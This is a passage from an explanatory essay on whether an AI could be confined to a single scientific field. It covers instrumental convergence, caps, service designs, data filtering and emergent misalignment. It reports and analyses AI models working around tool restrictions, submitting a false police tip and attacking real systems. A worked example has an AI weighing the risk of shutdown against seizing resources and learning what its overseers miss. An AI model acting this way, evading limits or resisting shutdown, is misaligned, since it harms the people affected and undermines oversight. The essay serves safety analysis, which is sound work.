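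An agent can have both a consequentialist goal and a constraint, as a chess player wants checkmate but makes only legal moves. "Only physics" could be a goal that specifies which outcomes count or a constraint that specifies which actions the AI may take. The two are easy to confuse, but only the constraint would keep the AI away from the minister.

Barnett and Gillen argue that people can define new science for an AI only by its outcome, not by a list of permitted steps, because if they knew the steps they would already have the result. The obstacles are also too varied to predict. In one of their examples, an AI designing a fusion rocket has to test a supplier's steel and, if the steel is poor, renegotiate or find another supplier. They conclude that an AI able to do science on this scale must behave roughly like the agent in the formula, though it need not calculate the sum and may also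 have constraints.

### The price of another digit

Suppose an AI's goal is to find as many correct digits as possible of the mass of a particle that weighs about 100 units. It records the particle's decays, and each decay gives an estimate that is typically off by 1 unit. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The sum of N such errors grows only as √N, and averaging divides this sum by N, so the average is typically off by 1/√N units. Each additional digit requires an error 10 times smaller, and therefore 100 times as much data.

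| Decays recorded | Typical error | Time needed at a million decays a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 days |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 year |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 years |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 10,000 years |

More data doesn't correct every error. If the detector always reads 0.001 too high, the average will be too high as well, and the AI will need a better instrument. A design that makes each estimate ten times as accurate also gives another digit from the same number of decays, and a superhuman physicist would presumably look for such designs first. But the digit after that still requires 100 times as much data, unless the AI finds another improvement of the same size.

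A human physicist stops somewhere in this table because she has other experiments to do and a life outside the laboratory. The AI has no other goals to weigh against the next digit. Doubling its data adds only about 0.15 of a digit, but the AI gains nothing by leaving the world's electricity to other people, so even that small gain is a reason to use the electricity itself.

Let the AI have a million decays already, ten years to go, and an accelerator that produces a million more each year. If it simply measures, it ends up with 11 million decays and gains ½ log₁₀ 11, or 0.52 of a digit. It could also campaign for a machine that is 100 times as productive. If the campaign succeeds and the new machine runs for the last five years, the total comes to 511 million decays and the gain to 1.35 digits. Suppose the campaign succeeds with probability p, and with probability q it alarms people so much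 that they switch the AI off at once, which leaves it with no gain. The expected gain from campaigning is

1.35p + 0.52(1 − p − q)

This is better than 0.52 as long as q is less than about 1.6p. With a 10% chance of getting the machine, the AI would accept up to a 16% chance of being switched off.

Overseers can therefore raise q to deter an AI that cares nothing for them. Doing so also gives the AI a reason to learn what they notice and what they miss, so even a physics AI ends up thinking about people. In the formula, an honest grant application and blackmail differ only in their values of p and q.

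### The same means for different ends

The accelerator is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency Bostrom described for agents with very different final goals to pursue the same means. Besides acquiring resources, his list of such means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and improving one's own abilities. All of these would help an AI measure the particle's mass. It won't measure the mass if people switch it off or retrain it to study frogs.

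Barnett and Gillen conclude that the AI would compete with people for resources. They add that it would have a further reason to take power away from people, who are among the few things able to stop it.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test how general the convergence is. He supposed that an agent's desires were picked at random and asked which choices it would tend to make. It leaned towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. But he found no reason to give better than even odds that it would improve its mind, protect its survival or seek resources, which are no help for many possible desires.

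This objection is fair against the claim that nearly any AI would acquire whatever resources it could, but it is weaker here because nobody would pick a physics AI's goals at random. Its makers would choose goals that require measurement and calculation, and the square-root rule shows why resources help with those. Even a goal in pure thought can require resources, because long calculations need computers.

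### An AI that wants to settle the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a strict limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to find out whether this Riemann hypothesis is true. The AI turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process, including the people who wanted the answer. According to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the scenario, the idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The goal is about as confined to a single field as a goal can be, since it doesn't mention people, money or even matter.

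On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They did this without destroying the solar system. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day.

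This doesn't test Bostrom's argument, which is about an unbounded maximiser, an agent that takes any action that raises its expected utility, however slightly, and never has a reason to stop. Claude was helping with a problem a person had chosen, and that person decided where to look and when they had finished. Nobody had given Claude the hypothesis as a final goal and left it free to choose the means. The proof does show that the problem needed far less than a solar system of computers, so the example is dated. But Bostrom could replace it with any open problem, or with the particle's next digit, which no single proof will supply.

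### Models that worked around restrictions

Better evidence comes from models that had a task and some freedom in how to do it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

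The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes its definition, in which a model that can't finish its assignment "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Getting past a fee to reach data fits this definition well. The task determined what counted as success, and the restriction was only an obstacle.

The best-known case fits less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Submitting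 the form was the task, as the model understood it, and the harm was a side effect.

In September, Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents, in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It noted as a mitigating factor that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and that in some cases they tried to stop. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Staying on task is reassuring if the worry is that an AI will develop schemes of its own. But the models attacked real systems in order to do the exercise, so their staying on task doesn't address the worry that a narrow task can have means outside itself.

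These reports bear on the requirement that a boundary be firm, because a model understood the restrictions well enough to find a way around them, and did so when it helped. The reports don't show a model gathering money or computers for a distant goal. The September incidents involved single copies of Claude that didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Training that rewards finished tasks may simply have produced a habit of continuing, much as the model in the grid experiment kept picking up a useless key. The incidents support the first step of the argument, that a limited goal doesn't limit means, much better than they support the last, that such an AI would seize whatever it could.

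### Results that matter outside their field

An AI could work only within its field and still change the world outside it, because people can use what it finds. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had yet discovered a use in war for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anybody would for many years.

He was already out of date about relativity. At the end of 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had used Einstein's relation between mass and energy to work out how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. His view of number theory went out of date later, in 1977, when Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a cipher, now called RSA, that uses the properties of primes.

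RSA encryption can be shown with small numbers. A bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send it the message 4, a customer works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Only the bank is supposed to know the 7, but anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate it. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A fast method of factoring would be a theorem about whole numbers that Hardy would have recognised as part of his subject, and it would also let people read many messages encrypted this way.

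On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the weaknesses may not involve RSA. They said that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Even so, both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

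Learning that a mathematical result might exist was enough to move markets before anybody outside had seen a method. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared during a week of official warnings and rumours. One US official told people they didn't have to hoard food.

The label "mathematics" did not indicate any of this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The July and December findings came from the same kind of work, but their consequences differed because of what banks and governments happened to have installed, which an AI confined to mathematics would have no reason to know.

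Hardy was a competent judge of number theory, and his wording was fairly careful, since "many years" turned out to be 37. His error suggests that nobody can promise in advance that feared outcomes will fall outside the boundary of a whole field, even someone who knows where that boundary lies. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that such findings also help defenders, who can replace a weak cipher before an enemy breaks it. But an AI that values only the theorem is indifferent between publishing the method and keeping it secret, so its goal gives it no reason to tell the defenders first.

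### Goals that an AI can finish

Much of the trouble with the particle's mass came from wanting as many digits as possible, so an obvious remedy is to ask for only six. This helps, and it needs no boundary around physics, because "the mass of this particle to six digits" means the same thing wherever the line between physics and chemistry is drawn.

Bostrom's book explains why giving an AI a goal it can finish may not be enough to limit it. He imagines an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps counting and checking. Likewise, an AI that is 99.9% sure of a six-digit measurement could use a second accelerator to become 99.99% sure. The gain is tiny, but the AI gives up nothing it values to get it. Even after proving the Riemann hypothesis, such an agent would still be unsure whether the computer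 that checked the proof had a fault.

The makers could tell the AI to stop once it is 99% sure. It would then have no reason to continue, but it would also have no reason to prefer a modest way of reaching that certainty. Renting time on an accelerator would score the same as stealing it. Engineers would have to add a preference for ordinary plans that use few resources, and then define "ordinary" and "few resources". That looks easier than defining physics, at least when the plan is to rent a machine that already exists.

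Barnett and Gillen also question whether engineers could install such a goal at all. Today's training adjusts a model according to how it behaves, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. They expect a trained AI to have a mixture of goals, and think it unlikely that all of them would stop influencing its actions when the job was done. In one of their examples, an AI trained to cure cancer comes to value understanding for its own sake. If it escaped control, it might build enormous instruments to study the light of certain stars, a pursuit close to pure physics.

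They are thinking of projects as large as the Manhattan Project, and they accept that AIs can be both safe and useful for simple work such as routine programming. Measuring a single mass seems closer to routine work than to such projects, unlike "find out what dark matter is". The remedy is therefore most convincing for small pieces of science. It also doesn't limit effects outside physics, since an AI could quickly find "the critical mass of plutonium to three digits" and the answer could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

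### Caps on resources and orders to halt

A cap limits the AI's actions. The AI may use a million decays and a thousand processors for a week, and then it must report what it has. For the particle's mass, the cap fixes the precision in advance, because a million decays give a typical error of 0.001, which the AI must accept. An electricity meter is a far better check on the AI than a philosopher of science's judgment about where a field ends, because the meter gives everyone the same reading, even as physics changes. The makers need a boundary around the AI and everything it uses, rather than around a field.

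An AI can get around that boundary. If it may use only a thousand processors, it could persuade a stranger to run part of the calculation on his own. In a small example, Claude used address-shortening services to get around a limit on a tool without breaking the tool. Barnett and Gillen call such limits "shallow constraints", which are easy to state but fail when a clever system looks for ways around them. They imagine a laboratory AI that must have little effect on the world outside. It learns that no substance may leave the laboratory, so it sends radio signals to computers elsewhere. A cap that operators enforce from outside, by controlling the power supply, is harder to get around than one the AI applies to itself. Neither kind of cap would have made much difference to the cryptographic findings, because a short proof can do as much damage as a long one.

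The agent on Hubinger's list that halts in unfamiliar situations also doesn't need a definition of physics. But the purpose of research is to explore unfamiliar situations. In Penzias and Wilson's place, this agent would have halted when it first detected the hiss in their antenna. Barnett and Gillen argue that new science requires an AI to learn facts and skills that were not in its training and to face new kinds of obstacles.

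Familiarity is also a poor guide to danger. An AI trained on ordinary text sees thousands of examples of people flattering politicians and asking for money, but hardly any of particles nobody has seen. It might therefore halt when it encounters a new particle but not when its plan involves flattering a politician. Halting works better if a person then decides each time whether the AI should continue. Barnett and Gillen think this kind of human direction would slow research a great deal, which is a real drawback, though people would want some results to be delayed.

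### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than an agent with lasting goals. Each service would do a particular kind of task with limited resources and time, then deliver its result. One might design a magnet, another fit a curve to the decays and a third check the fit for mistakes, while people decided what to ask for next. No part of the system would have the goal of finding the particle's mass.

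Drexler's proposal combines bounded goals with caps, and it needs boundaries between tasks rather than between fields. People can draw these wherever they like. A service that designs mirror coatings can belong to physics or to materials science, as long as it designs the coating and stops. Division of labour would then keep each system's interests narrow, much as it does among human specialists.

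Anthropic's reports partly support this idea. The models kept to their assigned tasks and showed no sign of a larger plan, as Drexler would expect of a service. But having a task with a clear end did not stop them from going around restrictions or, in the September cases, from attacking real systems. A service that has to find its own way to a result still chooses its means, though it has less room to choose when the task is smaller and more predictable.

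Somebody also has to combine the services' work. If people do this, they may become the slowest part of the project, and a rival who hands the planning to another AI will get ahead. Once a planning service can call on all the others, correct their failures and continue until the mass is known, the combination behaves like the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid, even if no component does. The proposal therefore depends on people keeping the planning for themselves. A customer might also use the results to harm others, even if the service that produced them has no goal beyond answering one question about neutrons.

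### An AI that only estimates

Bengio's Scientist AI goes further and removes the choice of action. It supplies the formula's P(x | a), the probability of each outcome given an action, but has no U to rank the actions. It might calculate that flattering the minister gives a 10% chance of a new accelerator, but this would not incline it to flatter her.

A prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a respected forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. An AI that chose its forecasts to make them come true would be acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues want training to reward honest estimates and never the consequences of announcing them. If that works, the means problem largely disappears for the AI itself. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a system able to do original science, and Barnett and Gillen give a reason for doubt. They think a researcher has to notice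 what it doesn't know and act to find out. When a Scientist AI didn't have enough data to answer a question, people would have to run the experiments.

People can also put the missing parts back. A short program could list a thousand plans, ask the Scientist AI how many digits each would yield, and carry out the best one. The result is the original agent, with U supplied by the program, and it would write to the minister if that plan scored highest. Keeping the system safe therefore requires an action limit on its users that covers what they connect the AI to. This limit doesn't have to mention physics.

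Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guard. Before another AI acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high. This is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with effects, because it could assess the release of a result as well as the purchase of an accelerator. It replaces the boundary around a field with a boundary around harm. People also disagree about what counts as harm, although they agree quite well about the worst cases. The guard would also have to know a great deal about people, so it couldn't be kept ignorant of them, as Hubinger's STEM AI is meant to be. Its estimates would be better for some results than for others. A guard in 2026 could easily identify the danger in publishing an attack on a cipher that banks use, but one in 1940 would probably have allowed the publication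 of Hardy's theorems.

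## What an AI learns when a field is taught by examples

An engineer who wanted to confine an AI to physics would probably use examples rather than a definition. She would collect many documents, label each one "physics" or "not physics", and train a program called a classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier assigns a label to any document, including those that physicists and philosophers argue about, but the position of the boundary it learns depends on the examples and on who labelled them.

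### How a classifier learns a subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built a classifier to remove medical knowledge from a language model's training text while leaving biology in. This required a label for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. They couldn't label millions of tokens by hand, so they used an existing language model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features, each responding to some theme. About 600 features had medical themes. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these strongly, or if it activated one at all and was next to a medical token. The second rule meant that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" could count, not just the last word.

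Next they trained a pair of small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on either side of "virus" show whether it belongs to medicine or to computer security. For each token, the pair produces a long list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the token is medical. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of 8.2 million example tokens as well as possible. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and every token with a higher probability counts as medical.

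The finished classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time. The labels themselves contained mistakes, and Rathi and Radford had chosen the details of the labelling rules "mostly by inspection". That is sensible engineering, but another team could inspect the same text and choose different rules, so learning from examples does not by itself produce a boundary that competent judges agree on.

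A classifier can also learn the wrong difference. If all the physics examples are journal papers and all the others are newspaper articles, it can get every label right by recognising footnotes. To prevent this when separating nuclear physics from other text, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, included general scientific papers in the same format among the other text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had almost only scientific papers as examples of dangerous biology, so they used a language model to rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. The subtasks of a physics AI would vary even more. "Ask the glassmaker when the mirrors will be ready" doesn't look like a paper or a lecture, so a classifier trained on either couldn't label it reliably.

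### Why selection magnifies a classifier's mistakes

Suppose an AI working on a physics problem has 1,000,000 possible subtasks, 10% of which are physics. A classifier screens them with the error rates of the 2015 citation census, which recognised 92.36% of physics papers and wrongly admitted 0.4576% of other papers. The AI then searches the admitted subtasks for the most rewarding ones. Suppose 1% of the physics subtasks and 10% of the non-physics subtasks are among the most rewarding.

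| | Physics | Outside physics | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible subtasks | 100,000 | 900,000 | 90% |
| Subtasks the classifier admits | 92,360 | 4,118 | 4% |
| Most rewarding of those admitted | 924 | 412 | 31% |

The classifier looks excellent until the AI starts choosing. Among all the subtasks the classifier admits, there is one outside physics for every 22 within it, but in the top group there is about one for every two. The ratio is worse there because the AI has concentrated on the part of the list where the mistakes are, not because the classifier has become less accurate.

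Only the error rates in this example were measured, and they were measured on finished papers, not subtasks. The number of subtasks, the 10% that are physics and the tenfold difference in reward are assumptions. The result depends heavily on the difference in reward. Outside subtasks would make up 82% of the top group if they were a hundred times as likely to reach it, and less than half a percent if they were a tenth as likely. There is some reason to expect the difference to favour outside subtasks for an AI that wants another digit of a particle's mass, because campaigning for a larger accelerator can be worth more than another year of measurement. There may be no such reason for an AI doing algebra.

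The census's error rates are also lower than a harder test would give, because its outside papers were easy to reject. O'Brien and colleagues used a harder test, in which most of the harmless documents were about biology, like the dangerous ones. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. It caught 98% of the dangerous papers, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Given the proportion of dangerous to harmless documents in the test, it must have flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In ordinary web text, where few pages are about biology, it flagged only about 8% of documents.

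Errors like these matter even if hard cases are rare. If 9,000 of the 900,000 outside subtasks are close to physics and the classifier admits half of them, the outside share of the admitted subtasks doubles to 8.5%, and outside subtasks make up nearly half of the top group.

An AI that can reword its subtasks also gets more than one attempt. If each version of a forbidden subtask independently has a 0.46% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is about 37% (1 − 0.9954¹⁰⁰). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a good classifier would reject most rewordings for the same reason, and this would lower the chance. But a clever AI could raise it by choosing its rewordings deliberately. A learned boundary may therefore work well on the documents people write and still fail the requirement that it stay firm when an AI gains by crossing it.

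### Leaving a subject out of the training text

Engineers can use a classifier before training, to choose the text an AI will learn from. The classifier then limits what the AI knows, and the AI can't search for the classifier's mistakes because it hasn't been trained yet.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training. The team tested the models on the removed subject with multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing gives 25%. On a version that didn't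 let the models compare the answers, the scores were 36% and 24%. The strictly filtered model's average on four tests of general ability was only slightly lower than the unfiltered model's, at 55.53% compared with 56.05%, and models with less strict filters scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

The ignorance persisted even after the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing biology. But the models did well on another test, in which each question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. A research AI has to read new papers, so a gap in its training would not stop it from reading about ministers when it needed to.

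The filtering may also work better on facts than on tendencies, and a goal is more like a tendency. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, a filter could keep a physics AI from knowing how a parliament passes a budget, but not from being inclined to flatter whoever controls the budget.

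Rathi and Radford used their medical classifier to filter the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid only the medical tokens rather than discarding whole documents. Their largest model then did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The model trained with hidden tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than normal in biology, and no worse in other sciences. With a good classifier, then, the damage to neighbouring subjects was small. Deliberately adding even a few wrong labels made the filter much less effective. Removing more text could compensate for this, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

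The filtered models knew almost no medicine, but a simple classifier could use their internal activity to tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as it could with an ordinary model's. After some training in refusing health questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. These results are encouraging for building a physics AI that notices when a task is outside physics. However, Rathi and Radford think the model may only be separating text like its training text from text unlike it, since the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A physics AI that used unfamiliarity to judge what was outside physics would stop at politics, but it might also stop at a new kind of particle.

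### Confining a subject to part of a network

Another approach lets the model learn everything but stores one subject where engineers can delete it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer. During training, biology articles could change only the reserved part. The researchers switched that part off for certain other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

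The model with the deleted part knew less biology than either of two filtered models. The first filtered model had read no biology articles, and the second had also read no medicine, chemistry or environmental science. In those three subjects, the model with the deleted part did better than the second filtered model but worse than the first. Leaving out only the biology articles also made a model worse at those three subjects, because they share so much with biology. Confining biology to the part that was deleted took about 5% more computing.

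The main advantage of confining a field to a reserved part of the network is that the method tolerates bad labels. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved part. They left up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled. In their largest model, the rest of the network learned no more Spanish from these than an ordinary model would have learned from 2% of them. Once the reserved part had started to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed that part.

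Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model a large general core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and could switch each module on or off after training. In principle, an engineer could use this method to build an AI that studies all of physics except nuclear physics. When every text was labelled, the method worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and used a fifth of the compute. This result held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

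With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues' method removed a subject more effectively than filtering did. Their model predicted text in the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model at 60% still has considerable skill at predicting such text, although part of that skill is general competence in English, which no one would want to remove.

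The researchers defined nuclear physics using existing collections, including a US Department of Energy archive, so their method enforces a boundary that librarians and authors had already drawn. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. The journals' subject codes showed considerable overlap in nuclear physics. The researchers also measured how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as how much it could help a bomb designer.

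### Subjects as clusters inside a model

These experiments also provide evidence that fields have real boundaries. If subjects blended smoothly into one another, unlabelled Spanish stories would not have tended to go where the labelled ones went, and deleting a module would have slightly worsened performance on every subject. Texts on the same subject seem to share features that group them together, much as citation patterns group physics papers.

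Some models develop these groupings without any labels. Many large language models contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *EMO* (2026) describes a model in which all the tokens of a document must use the same limited pool of experts. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, groups of experts come to specialise in subjects. The model does not use ready-made labels such as "math" and "biology" because these are hard to obtain, can be ambiguous and carry human biases. The groups are therefore some evidence for subject boundaries that people did not define, but nothing guarantees that any group will match what a physicist calls physics.

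Ordinary mixture-of-experts models show a weaker pattern. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), neurons that serve only one subject are concentrated in certain experts, though each expert still contains a mixture. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off particular attention heads, the components that relate one token to others, removes specific abilities and leaves other abilities largely intact.

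If an AI's knowledge of one field could be separated from the rest of its knowledge, it would be easier to limit what the AI knows, and a monitor might be better able to see which subject it was thinking about. That doesn't mean the AI's goals could be separated in the same way. For example, a physicist's ambition isn't about optics, even though some of her knowledge is.

### Whether an AI trained on one field could compete

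Every experiment so far has removed one subject and kept the rest. A physics-only AI would require removing everything except physics, so the small drawbacks of removing one subject are little evidence of how well it would work. O'Brien and colleagues discarded about a twelfth of their documents, while a laboratory that kept only physics would discard nearly all of them.

When researchers repeated the 2015 citation census in 2019, with a longer list of journals and later data, they counted about 7.7 million physics papers. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, those papers contain 77 billion tokens. That is a seventh of what O'Brien's models were trained on, and those models were not meant to compete with the best of their size. A model also learns language poorly from a single subject. Roland and colleagues tried an older design with a separate module for each topic and no general core. On children's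 stories, its modules were about as good at their own topics as an ordinary model after 18% of its training, compared with 95% for the design with a core. The modules without a core did worse because each had to learn basic English from its own small share of the text.

Narrow systems can still excel at narrow jobs, as AlphaFold does at predicting the shapes of proteins. But the physicist Miles Cranmer, who helped found a project to build broader scientific models, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* that he doesn't think specialisation is enough, because machine learning does badly on cases unlike its training examples. In his view, chatbots seem to cope with new situations because they have trained on so many different things that hardly anything is new to them. When some colleagues proposed a language model just for astrophysics, he was sceptical,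 partly because language models handle numbers poorly. His project instead trains on numerical data from many sciences, including simulations and observations of stars, a range narrower than the internet but much broader than one field.

In his interview in early 2025, Cranmer thought that the kind of extrapolation that led from Einstein's equations to black holes was beyond machine learning. The mathematical results of 2026 make that judgement look dated, but they strengthen his case for breadth. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about people's lives. This isn't a controlled comparison, which would need a mathematics-only model trained with the same resources. Such a model would have one advantage, since a proof checker can mark any number of attempts and so provide practice that written mathematics can't.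 The evidence still favours general training, and a laboratory that chose a single field for safety should expect to fall behind.

Training an AI only on mathematics might not keep it ignorant of the world, because mathematics textbooks also contain information about the world. A chapter on percentages mentions wages and loans, a chapter on probability describes patients taking medical tests, and the author thanks students in the preface. A model can learn a surprising amount from such details. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrase in them.

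Engineers could avoid most of this by training on formal proofs, which don't mention wages or patients. If an AI only searched for such proofs, a proof checker would decide whether it had succeeded, so it would gain nothing by modelling its readers, just as a chess program gains nothing by modelling its opponent's personal life. This is a good case for a narrow AI in pure mathematics, but a weaker one for physics. Somebody has to judge whether a physics experiment is convincing and whether a question is worth asking, and an AI trained on those judgements would learn what impresses physicists.

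### Narrow training with broad effects

A more practical approach is to start with a general model and narrow it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them to the user. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

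Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and the team's controls make it hard to dismiss. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Learning about security flaws was apparently harmless, but the models generalized something about the kind of assistant that would hide them.

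Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 12 other models, fine-tuning each twice. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both very large, became misaligned in both runs. The misalignment also appeared late in training, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping earlier, which kept 93% of the new skill on average. They conclude that the misalignment results from training for too long.

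That conclusion looks sound for insecure code but may be too optimistic for other subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Much smaller models can also generalise from bad advice. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe answers to medical or sports questions, then counted unsafe answers about cooking, home repairs and other subjects.

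They found that the rate of unsafe answers in a new subject rose predictably with the rate in the trained subject. They converted each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the relationship was roughly a straight line, and for each pair of subjects the line was much the same across most of the models. Changing the usual training settings, such as the learning rate, changed both rates together, so the model stayed on the line. Models that gave less bad advice in other subjects had mostly learned less of it in the trained subject.

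Training only the last three layers flattened the line, which usefully reduced the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs but didn't stop it. The slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Suppose that in both cases a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions also gives them to 10% of repair questions. If training raises the medical figure to 84%, the repair figure rises to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the flatter one.

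Flattery spread even more freely. Models that learned to flatter people who asked legal questions also flattered people who asked about money or sport at nearly the same rate, whichever layers the researchers trained. A physics AI that learned to please its supervisors with agreeable answers about detectors might therefore do the same with a government minister, even without any training in politics.

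Several studies suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already play, rather than building a new habit for one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity present in a model before any bad training. When the researchers blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. They studied only one model, and in others it may be easier to prevent the misalignment without preventing the narrow learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in similar ways for training questions and unrelated ones, although the resulting misalignment is uneven.

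An AI rewarded for good results in physics could learn the goal "get results in physics" or the goal "get results that people reward", since the rewards fit both. Some researchers argue that broad misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and fits the training examples better. If goals behave the same way, training might favour the broader goal even when every example is about physics. Nobody has shown this for goals as specific as getting results in one science.

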